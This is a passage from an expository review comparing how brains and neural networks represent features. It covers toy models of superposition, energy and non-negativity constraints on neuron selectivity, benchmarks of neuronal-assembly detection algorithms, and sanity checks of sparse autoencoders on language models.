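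His example of a green apple and a yellow pear raises a more serious problem. Adding up separate features loses the information about which colour belongs to which object, as with the blue triangle and the red square. This would happen even if the features' directions were all perpendicular, so reducing overlap would not fix it. Garagnani's network avoids the problem because each whole item has its own assembly, and a deep network could likewise have a feature for "green apple".

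He also claims that backpropagation, the standard training method, prevents any unit from becoming fully selective. Dravid and colleagues found a JavaScript neuron that comes close enough to full selectivity to make this doubtful as a general rule. Klindt and colleagues found more direct evidence when they gave a vision transformer two objects at once and its activity was additive. His argument leaves out a further advantage of language models, which keep a separate list of numbers for every token. "Apple" and "car" can therefore be active at the same time in different places, and attention can combine them when both are relevant to a later token.

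## Training experiments on when neurons specialise and when they share

Garagnani's claim about backpropagation concerns which codes training can produce. Researchers can test such claims by training many small networks, changing one condition at a time and comparing the resulting codes. They can't do this with a brain, but they can give an artificial network some of a brain's constraints and see whether its neurons become more selective.

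### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind. Their networks received a list of feature values f, compressed it into a shorter list h = Wf, and rebuilt the original as

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The experimenters also chose how much an error in each feature counted, which they called its importance. They therefore knew the true features, as nobody does for a language model.

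In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU kept only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse the features were.

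The reason is clearest when a single feature i is present with value 1. The error is then

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where I stands for importance and the sum covers the absent features. The left-hand term is the cost of representing feature i badly, and the sum is the cost of interference. A negative dot product costs nothing, because the ReLU removes it. Two opposite directions therefore cause errors only when both features are present, which is rare if the features are sparse. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31. The trained networks removed this positive interference with a slightly negative bias, and made the directions longer to restore the strength of the feature that was present.

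With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The shares clustered at particular fractions, such as ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Different groups lay at right angles to each other, so only a few features could interfere with any given one.

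These networks also provide some evidence about what the angles between features mean. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if the layer had room, and side by side if it didn't. When features were less sparse, the network could represent such a pair with a single direction for their average. So the angle between two features that often occur together may depend on how crowded the layer is, even when their relationship in the data is the same.

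Later work supports the general result, that sparsity encourages features to share dimensions, more than it supports the specific shapes they form. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a network with a simpler, quadratic activation function, which makes the best arrangement of features easier to calculate. As Shi and colleagues explain, features of intermediate importance share dimensions in that model only if the average fourth power of a feature's value is more than three times the square of its average squared value. A feature that is +1 or −1 when present and zero otherwise meets this condition if it is present on fewer than a third of inputs. Sparsity therefore encourages sharing in this model too, but the features form one large overlapping block instead of small polygons. Shi and colleagues also describe models by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated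 features form clusters and rings, and each feature helps a decoder recover the others.

The toy models show that training can produce superposition. They can't show how much of it a language model has, but there is some indirect evidence. The squared overlap between random directions shrinks in proportion to one over the number of dimensions, and in one regime of the toy models the error does too. Shi and colleagues report that fits to language models support a connection, though its mechanism is still unknown.

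### Adding neurons to the toy model

Elhage and colleagues do not count the hidden dimensions in these first networks as neurons. The reconstructed features depend only on WᵀW, which stays the same when all the feature directions are rotated together. When they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf), rotating the directions could change the output, and the features lined up with neurons.

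How closely features lined up with individual neurons depended on sparsity. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to one feature when features were present on at least half of inputs. With sparser features, the three most important ones kept their own neurons while the next three shared the other two. When features were present on 4 per cent of inputs or fewer, every feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is a small version of the code with two active neurons per pattern. The published results are the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, because the networks often got stuck in worse solutions.

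The hidden ReLU did not help with this task, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires it. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron still responded to only one feature when each feature was present in 30 per cent of inputs. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron responded to many features. Between these levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if only its strongest responses are examined. The JavaScript neurons and the 100 pictures illustrate the same problem.

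### Sharing with neurons to spare

All these networks had more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, studied networks with at least one neuron for every feature and found that some neurons still responded to several. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*. Random starting weights can make one neuron respond slightly more strongly than the others to two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both responses. Noise in the hidden layer, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can keep both features on that neuron afterwards.

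Spare neurons don't prevent features from sharing. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature. With 10,000 neurons, the chance of at least one shared neuron would be about 39 per cent.

Starting conditions also mattered in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), which used 512 features. Networks whose biases started negative on average learned more selective neurons than networks whose biases started near zero. Among networks with more than 512 neurons, the more selective ones also had lower error. Training that produced mixed neurons in these larger networks had therefore missed a better solution, rather than found a good way to cope with a shortage of neurons.

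These experiments make it harder to infer from a finished network why its neurons mix features. Adding neurons should remove most of the mixing if a shortage of dimensions causes it. If the mixing is an accident of training, starting from different random weights should change which features share a neuron.

### Firing rates that cannot be negative

Neurons in the brain face constraints that the toy models mostly lacked. A firing rate can't fall below zero, and spikes use energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some networks these two constraints push independent factors into separate neurons.

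Suppose two neurons have to represent an animal's position on a track and the pitch of a sound. Both range from −1 to 1, and every combination can occur. In a separate code, one neuron follows position and the other follows pitch. Each needs a baseline rate of 1 so that its activity never becomes negative. In a mixed code, one neuron might follow 0.8 × position − 0.6 × pitch, and the other 0.6 × position + 0.8 × pitch. Each sum can fall as low as −1.4, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.4. Activity varies by the same total amount in both codes, but the squared baselines add up to 3.92 in the mixed code and only 2 in the separate one. If energy use grows with squared activity, the separate code uses less energy.

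The main theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct those mixtures exactly, with a fixed limit on the strength of its output weights. The factors are independent and have the same symmetric range, and the mixing keeps them at right angles. Under these conditions, in every code with the lowest possible energy, each neuron responds to at most one factor.

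The published version left out a necessary condition, which is that activity must be a linear function of the factors. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the mistake, Whittington and colleagues added the condition and gave a counterexample. Take e₁ and e₂ to be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four neurons fire at the rates

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v)

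Each neuron depends on both factors, and none needs a baseline, because one neuron of each pair covers the positive values and the other covers the negative ones. The average energy is ⅔, compared with 4⁄3 for the best linear code with the same budget for output weights. A code that uses separate opposing pairs for e₁ and e₂ also has an average energy of ⅔. So once neurons can work in opposing pairs, using separate neurons saves no energy over using mixed ones.

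Real neurons are nonlinear, so the case that this theory describes brains rests mostly on the experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on mixtures of six independent factors, with penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. With all three penalties, each neuron came to follow one factor. When any one penalty was removed, neurons mixed factors again. Deeper networks with ReLU neurons also separated the factors, but only in the later layers when the inputs were nonlinear mixtures, probably because the early layers still had to undo the nonlinearity.

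A penalty on total activity, the usual way to make a code sparse, did not separate these factors. This seems to conflict with the toy models of superposition, where Elhage and colleagues report that such a penalty easily removes superposition but increases the error. The two results are compatible because the data differ. A sparsity penalty favours separate neurons for features that rarely occur together, but slightly favours mixing for factors that vary all the time. If two features never occur together and one has value 1, the total activity is 1 when each feature has its own neuron and 1.41 when both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. If two factors are always present and vary uniformly between −1 and 1, the average total (ignoring signs) is 1 for the separate code and about 0.94 for the rotated one.

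Whittington and colleagues also proved that if only one of several categories is present at a time, the non-negative code that uses the least energy gives each category its own neurons. They suggest this may explain why some cells respond to a single person or concept. The explanation only partly fits these cells, because associated concepts share some neurons. The theorem requires at least one neuron per category and does not account for useful associations between categories.

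### Which combinations occur

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that separating factors requires less than full independence between them. Separation depends most on whether extreme values of the factors can occur together.

In the position and pitch example, suppose a single neuron follows position + pitch. If the lowest position sometimes occurs with the lowest pitch, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, which squares to 4, while the squared baselines of two separate neurons add up to only 2. But if that combination never occurs, and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of just 1.2. Its square is 1.44, so mixing now gives the lower total. With uncorrelated factors, mixing is better when the mixed neuron's baseline is below √2, or about 1.41. For correlated factors the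 condition has an extra term, but separate neurons are always best if all the extreme combinations occur.

Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact test for linear networks. The test uses an ellipse calculated from the correlations and the lowest values. The best code is separate if and only if the region spanned by the data encloses this ellipse. In one demonstration, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

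Nonlinear networks followed the same trend, but not an exact rule. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When activity was kept non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised, separate hidden neurons represented the two answers. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data caused far more mixing than introducing an equally strong correlation that kept those combinations. Recurrent networks that had to produce two rhythms also mixed them if one frequency was an exact multiple of the other, because such rhythms never pass through every combination of high and low.

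The theory also offers an explanation for two experiments that seemed to disagree. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal grid. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid but left the cells purely spatial, while Boccara and colleagues found that the grid warped towards the rewards. Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day. Butler's group alternated fixed sites with random ones, so any position could occur with any reward location, though some combinations were more common. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track position and reward in many simulated rooms, and found that neurons mixed the two only when no room had random rewards. The theory explains these existing results well, but testing it as a prediction would still require varying the reward sites in animals.

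Neurons can also appear to have mixed selectivity because the experimenter left out a variable. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed just one of them. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third were mixed, because its position partly predicted the positions of the other two. Researchers who label neurons in a language model from a list of known properties could make the same mistake.

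The implications for superposition are less clear. Both theories assume at least as many neurons as factors and exact recovery of every factor, which rules out superposition. They explain why a network with enough neurons would represent factors in separate neurons, but not which features should share neurons when there are too few. Requiring exact recovery also gives rare inputs too much influence. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very improbable combinations. A network whose training data almost never paired Christmas with July might therefore represent the two as if they never occurred together.

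### Splitting neurons without adding connections

The penalty on squared weights in these experiments roughly represents the resources that biological neurons need to maintain strong synapses. It helped to separate factors only when combined with the other constraints. A penalty meant to make the weights sparse did not separate the factors. None of these penalties depends on the distance between neurons, and Dorrell and colleagues leave sparse connections and anatomical limits to future work.

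Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the effect of spreading a fixed number of connections over more neurons. Their basic task was to decide whether a logical formula was true. The formula had eight clauses of four variables each, and it was true if all four variables in at least one clause were true. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons, then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves. The halves needed extra output connections, so Kong and colleagues removed the weakest weights to keep the number of connections the same, then trained the network further.

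The unsplit network, which also received the further training, reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. The network reached 99.4 per cent when the split kept the four variables of each clause together, and 88.7 per cent when the split was random. The weights for different clauses also overlapped less after splitting, and across networks of different widths, larger reductions in overlap were associated with larger gains in accuracy.

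The random split gives the more informative result because it uses no knowledge of the features. Two clauses can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their variables reach it. Splitting each neuron in two doubles the number of neurons but gives each a random half of the inputs, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. That random half also usually lacks some of the variables in any given clause, which may be why random splits helped less than splits based on the features.

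A control experiment supports the idea that reduced interference explains the gain. Networks with the same number of neurons and connections, but with overlapping inputs to the split neurons, generally did worse. In image classification, splitting helped most in the narrowest networks, and the advantage shrank as the networks grew unless the number of classes grew too. The efficiency gain was modest. In one case, a split network matched an unsplit one that had about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. On images, splits based on an estimate of the features did no better than random ones, so the estimate had probably missed the true features.

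Adding neurons to an ordinary dense layer also adds connections, whereas a brain area can have many neurons with few inputs each. Kong and colleagues show that using many sparsely connected neurons can reduce sharing even when the total number of connections is fixed. However, they imposed the sparse wiring themselves and tested only small networks, none of which were transformers.

### The status of neuron axes in brains and transformers

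A cortical neuron can't fire at a negative rate, its spikes use energy, and its connections take up space. A coordinate of the residual stream has none of these properties, and the architecture gives its axis no special role. An MLP neuron is in between, because a nonlinearity acts on it separately but the transformer does the same arithmetic whether or not the neuron is active.

When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a toy model, features moved towards the neuron axes, at least until the features became very sparse. This is direct evidence that the nonlinearity matters, and it makes individual MLP neurons a reasonable place to look for features, even if most neurons turn out to represent several.

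Elhage and colleagues show from the architecture, without measurements, that a network with a rotated residual stream would work equally well. Training might still favour some axes, because common training methods choose a separate step size for each weight, which makes the result depend on the axes. Anyone who relies on the coordinates being arbitrary should therefore check this in the trained model.

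Specialisation also depends on keeping activity non-negative and penalising it. When Whittington and colleagues removed either constraint, neurons mixed factors again. Their networks were small, with independent factors and plenty of neurons. In many current language models, MLP neurons can take negative values, and training usually penalises large weights but not activity. These results therefore suggest that a transformer's neurons would be less selective than those of a brain area that represents the same factors. Nobody has tested this by adding and removing the constraints in a large language model.

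The compute or energy that neurons use when active could also affect superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that if only active neurons used resources, a network could replace a shared neuron with a dedicated one for each feature and use about the same amount, because the dedicated neurons would be silent most of the time. Their preliminary calculations suggest that superposition is not the best solution under those conditions. They therefore expect less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on each token. The same reasoning applies partly to brains, because silent neurons use less energy than active ones but still have to be built and maintained.

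Brains and transformers also learn by different rules. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the final error, while a synapse changes mainly in response to the activity of the two cells it connects and to chemical signals that reach many synapses at once. The experiments here all trained networks by following the gradient of an error, so they don't show whether this difference changes the code. Whittington and Dorrell's theorems describe the best possible code, which would be the same for any rule that reached it. But incidental polysemanticity shows that the result also depends on how training proceeds, and training could proceed differently under a local rule like the brain's. A fair test would train the same network with each rule, using the same data and objective, and count how many features each neuron represents.

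## Testing assembly detection and sparse autoencoders against known answers

Counting the features a neuron represents is easy in a toy model, because the experimenter chose the features. In a brain or a language model, an algorithm has to find them first, and the count may depend on the algorithm. Researchers in both fields have measured this dependence by planting known patterns in artificial data and checking which ones an algorithm recovers.

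### Finding assemblies from correlations between neurons

One family of methods detects assemblies from correlations in neurons' firing. In *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011) count each neuron's spikes in short time bins, rescale the counts so that every neuron has the same mean and variance, and calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons. Principal component analysis then finds the patterns across neurons that account for most of the correlation. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the total variance it accounts for.

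If the neurons fired independently and the recording never ended, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite recording, chance correlations spread them out. For n neurons and B time bins, random matrix theory puts almost all of them between

(1 − √(n/B))² and (1 + √(n/B))²

If 40 neurons fire independently over 8,000 time bins, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix should lie between about 0.86 and 1.15, the Marčenko–Pastur bounds. Suppose instead that four of the neurons form an assembly, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. They contribute one eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, and three of 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. One eigenvalue lies above the upper bound, which indicates one assembly. Four lie outside the bounds in total, which matches the number of neurons in the assembly. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found that both counts were accurate in simulations if the assemblies were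 active often and strongly enough. In one set of simulations, the neurons had to fire at five times their usual rate when the assembly was active.

Overlap is a problem because principal components are always at right angles, while assemblies that share neurons are not. For example, two equally strong assemblies might have five neurons each and share two. The first component gives positive weights to all eight neurons, so it rises when either assembly is active. The second gives positive weights to the three neurons found only in one assembly, negative weights to the three found only in the other, and zero to the shared pair. Neither component represents an assembly, although together they span the right two-dimensional subspace.

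Independent component analysis (ICA) can fix this by choosing new directions within the subspace, along which the distribution of activity is as far as possible from a bell curve. An assembly that is usually silent and occasionally very active has such a distribution, whereas a mixture of several assemblies looks more like a bell curve. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues instead grouped neurons by their positions in the subspace. Their method recovered three planted assemblies even though one neuron belonged to all three and another to two.

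The Marčenko–Pastur bounds also assume that successive time bins are independent. This is a poor assumption for calcium imaging because the fluorescent indicator brightens when a neuron fires and then fades over a second or so. For 469 neurons recorded for an hour in half-second bins, the upper bound is 1.58. If the slow signal made those 7,200 bins equivalent to only 1,800 independent ones, the correct bound would be 2.28, and any eigenvalue between the two bounds would produce a false assembly.

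Circular shifts provide a null model without this assumption. The analyst shifts each neuron's recording forward by a random amount and wraps the end around to the beginning. Each neuron keeps its slow fluctuations, but its timing relative to other neurons becomes random. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how large the eigenvalues get by chance. The shifts also destroy any coordination that comes from a shared stimulus, so an assembly that passes this test could still be a set of neurons with similar tuning. See and colleagues dealt with that possibility separately by combining spikes from different repetitions of the same sound.

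### Finding assemblies from repeated population states

Another family of methods compares time bins instead of neurons. Each bin has a pattern of active and silent neurons, and these methods treat similar patterns as appearances of the same assembly. Similarity graph clustering (SGC) keeps only the bins with unusually high activity, links each pattern to the ones most similar to it, and searches for tightly linked groups. A statistical model estimates the number of groups, and the average pattern of each group shows which neurons belong to the assembly.

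In *Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks*, Herzog, Morales and colleagues (2021) look for firing patterns that have many close neighbours and are far from any denser region, and build a cluster around each one. They count a neuron as a core member of a cluster if its firing correlates with the cluster's activation times more strongly than it does in 99.9 per cent of random shuffles of those times. A neuron can be a core member of several clusters. In simulated recordings of 300 neurons with 12 planted assemblies, the method found the right number of assemblies, while an established alternative found too few.

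These clustering methods assign each time bin to a single assembly. If two assemblies are active in the same bin, the combined pattern may end up in either assembly's cluster or in a new one. The simulations by Herzog and colleagues did not test this, because they allowed at most one active assembly per bin.

### Eight algorithms on the same recordings

In *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data*, Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill (2018) ran eight algorithms on the same simulated recordings. By default, the recordings had 469 neurons and ten assemblies of about 16 neurons each. Each neuron fired at a background rate of 1 to 6 spikes per second, and at six times that rate when its assembly was active. Each assembly was active for half a second about every 100 seconds. Mölter and colleagues turned the spikes into a fluorescence signal with a half-life of one second and sampled it twice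 a second for an hour.

Each algorithm's score depended on how closely every planted assembly matched the most similar recovered one, and how closely every recovered assembly matched the most similar planted one. Similarity was the number of neurons the two assemblies shared divided by the number in at least one of them. Matching in both directions penalises false discoveries. An algorithm that recovers all ten planted assemblies perfectly but adds ten others containing no neurons from any planted assembly scores about 0.67 out of 1.

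| Algorithm | Method | Simulated recordings | Assemblies found in a zebrafish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | Groups similar activity patterns on a graph | Accurate | 8 |
| ICA-CS | ICA, with circular shifts as the null model | Accurate | 5 |
| ICA-MP | ICA, with the Marčenko–Pastur bounds and a further test | Accurate | 2 |
| Promax-CS | Components that need not be at right angles, with circular shifts | Mostly accurate, but too few assemblies in large populations | 5 |
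| CORE | Clusters averaged activity patterns | Fairly accurate, but too many assemblies when many were present | 1 |
| SVD | Decomposes a map of similarities between patterns | Often the right number, but the wrong neurons | 5 |
| Promax-MP | As Promax-CS, but with the Marčenko–Pastur bounds | Too many assemblies, especially in large populations | 16 |
| FIM-X | Searches for sets of neurons that repeatedly fire together | Too many assemblies | 27 |

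The two Promax versions differ only in their null model, so comparing them shows how much that choice matters. Promax-MP, which used bounds that assume independent time bins, found more assemblies as the population grew. Sampling the signal more often also made Promax-MP and FIM-X less accurate, because they found extra assemblies in the extra data. FIM-X found too many even though it discarded any group whose size and frequency also occurred in shuffled recordings.

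Even the better algorithms (SGC, both ICA versions and Promax-CS) detected nothing when active neurons fired at less than about twice their background rate. They also needed about half an hour of recording to find a steady number of assemblies. All the algorithms did poorly on very small assemblies.

All eight methods lost accuracy as the overlap between assemblies increased, up to the tested maximum of 35 per cent of the smaller assembly. Mölter and colleagues nevertheless describe SGC and ICA-CS as "quite robust" to overlap, so the loss was presumably gradual for those two. Assemblies of concept cells would fall at the easy end of this range, because even closely associated concepts share only about 4 per cent of their neurons. But these simulations, too, provide little evidence about assemblies that are active together. With the default settings, each assembly was active in about 36 of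 the 7,200 time bins, so any given pair would rarely have coincided.

To test the algorithms on real data, Mölter and colleagues recorded 160 neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area, of a larval zebrafish. The fish saw small spots at 11 positions, 20 times each. The average response to each spot served as a reference assembly. Three of the spots produced weak, overlapping responses, so they expected between 8 and 11 assemblies. The algorithms found between 1 and 27 assemblies, and SGC came closest to the reference.

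Every algorithm found assemblies whose order across the tectum matched the order of the spots, so an analyst who had run only FIM-X would have had little reason to doubt its 27 assemblies. The reference is imperfect, because neurons that respond to the same spot may not form a functional unit, and some of the extra assemblies may have been real. But the algorithms' counts were very different and at most one can be right. Mölter and colleagues concluded that earlier results from such algorithms may need to be re-evaluated.

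### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity h and calculates

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, the two b terms are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. Each entry of z is the value of one latent. Each latent has a reading direction, its row of W_enc, and a writing direction, its column of W_dec. Researchers usually treat the writing direction as the estimate of a feature.

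The L1 version is trained to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Olshausen and Field used essentially the same objective for images, but they searched for the best weights for each image, while the autoencoder calculates all its latents with one linear map and a nonlinearity. The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If only one feature is present, with value 1, and a latent has exactly the right direction, the objective is lowest when the latent's value z is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2.

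TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents, so they need no penalty and avoid this shrinkage. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activity from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, so training tends to put common, general features first.

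Principal and independent component analysis can find at most as many patterns as there are recorded neurons, so in a transformer layer they cannot find more features than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, and a typical one for a layer of 2,304 dimensions has 73,728 latents. Mölter and colleagues regard estimating the number of assemblies as the central difficulty of all the methods they tested. With an autoencoder, the researcher instead has to choose the number of latents in advance.

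### Planting features in artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent.

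In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

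This layer was very crowded, however, and the failures may not carry over to a less crowded one. It had 100 dimensions, while the compressed sensing formula k ln(n/k) puts the number needed for 20 active features out of 3,200 at about 101, before any constant factor. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a test that was easier in this respect but harder in others. It planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The same formula gives 210 dimensions, so the layer was more than three times as wide. Two-thirds of the features formed trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" could be active only if its parent, "dog", was active too. Other features were correlated, and some were much rarer than others. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language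 models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent signalled the presence of its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, at about 0.88, although their reconstructions were relatively poor. Autoencoders that used matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain the remaining activity, had the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these reconstructions improved while the matches got worse, apparently because this more flexible method was fitting the interference between features.

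For comparison, linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an average score of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. This shows that the features were easy to read from the activity and that interference alone does not explain the autoencoders' errors. Autoencoders never get those labels, so the score does not show what an unsupervised method should achieve.

Every planted feature in these two tests was a single direction, which is the most favourable case for a sparse autoencoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test with 48 planted shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, each in its own subspace. TopK autoencoders captured the subspaces best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels, further analysis of the trained autoencoder could still recover the shapes, so a dictionary can preserve a structure that is not apparent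 from its individual latents.

All of these tests use activity that researchers generated directly. Trained networks are harder to check because nobody has the correct list of their features. A partial check is possible for a network that plays chess, because researchers know where every piece is. They can test whether any latent signals a knight on F3, an example from Korznikov and colleagues. But the network may represent the position in other terms, such as which squares are under attack, so a missing knight latent would not prove that the autoencoder had failed.

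### Splitting, absorption and hedging

As a dictionary grows, several latents for narrower features often replace a single latent for a general one. A small autoencoder might have one latent for dogs, and a larger one might have separate latents for poodles and terriers. This *splitting* makes the number of latents a poor estimate of the number of features, but it isn't always a mistake, because the network may well represent both the general feature and the narrower ones.

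*Absorption* is a clearer failure. Suppose the "maths" feature adds (1, 0) to the activity and the "algebra" feature adds (0, 1). Algebra texts are also maths texts, so their activity is (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent for each feature reconstructs this perfectly with two active latents, whose values total 2. If the "algebra" latent instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activity perfectly on its own, with a value of 1.41. This second solution is sparser, but its "maths" latent is inactive on algebra texts, even though the network represents them as maths.

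Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for silent latents of this kind, whatever the cause. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated it. Their main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to describe, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

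The new texts fit the latents even when they failed to activate them. Human judges rated 79 per cent of these failed texts as indistinguishable from texts that did activate the latent, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts. Most latents passed the test, but the procedure excluded 79 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionaries because they were too rare or too dependent on long contexts. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

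Concept-cell experiments include an equivalent test, a second session with new pictures of the same person. This session can reveal related inputs that a unit does not respond to, which a list of activating inputs would not show.

A dictionary that is too small causes a different problem, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call *hedging*. A latent that cannot represent two correlated features separately may point partly towards both, because this lowers the average error. In their tests, stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the F1 score. A larger dictionary should reduce hedging but may increase splitting and absorption, so no size is clearly right.

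### Different features from the same data

The result of training also depends on the random starting weights, or seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, but TopK did best at recovering planted features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, so a design that suits artificial data may not suit a real network.

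Peng and colleagues found much higher agreement, about 70 per cent, between small dictionaries and larger ones. They used different models and a different comparison, but part of the gap may come from rare features, which only large dictionaries include. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

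Gerasimov and colleagues also planted features that each occupied a subspace of several dimensions. Separate training runs found the same subspace but divided it into different latents. When assemblies overlap, principal components can also find the right subspace but give the wrong directions within it. If the network uses the whole subspace, as it might for the days of the week, there may be no correct way to divide it into single directions. Matching latents one by one then underestimates how well two dictionaries agree.

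### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

Even a stable latent could owe its apparent meaning to the evaluation. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what an autoencoder could learn and checked how much its scores fell. In one baseline, the writing directions stayed at random values. In another, the reading directions did. A third allowed the writing directions to change, but only while each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

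| Evaluation | Fully trained | Writing directions near random start | Random writing directions | Random reading directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Identifying a concept from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

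Random guessing would score 0.50 at identifying concepts. The task in the last row is, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Language models also wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict when each latent would be active. By this measure, latents near their random start were almost as easy to interpret (0.88) as fully trained ones (0.90).

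The results look less dramatic when each metric is considered separately. No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every metric, and the versions with completely random directions were far behind on reconstruction and clearly behind on editing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained autoencoders scored significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing.

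The "near random" limit is also loose enough that these latents could have learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

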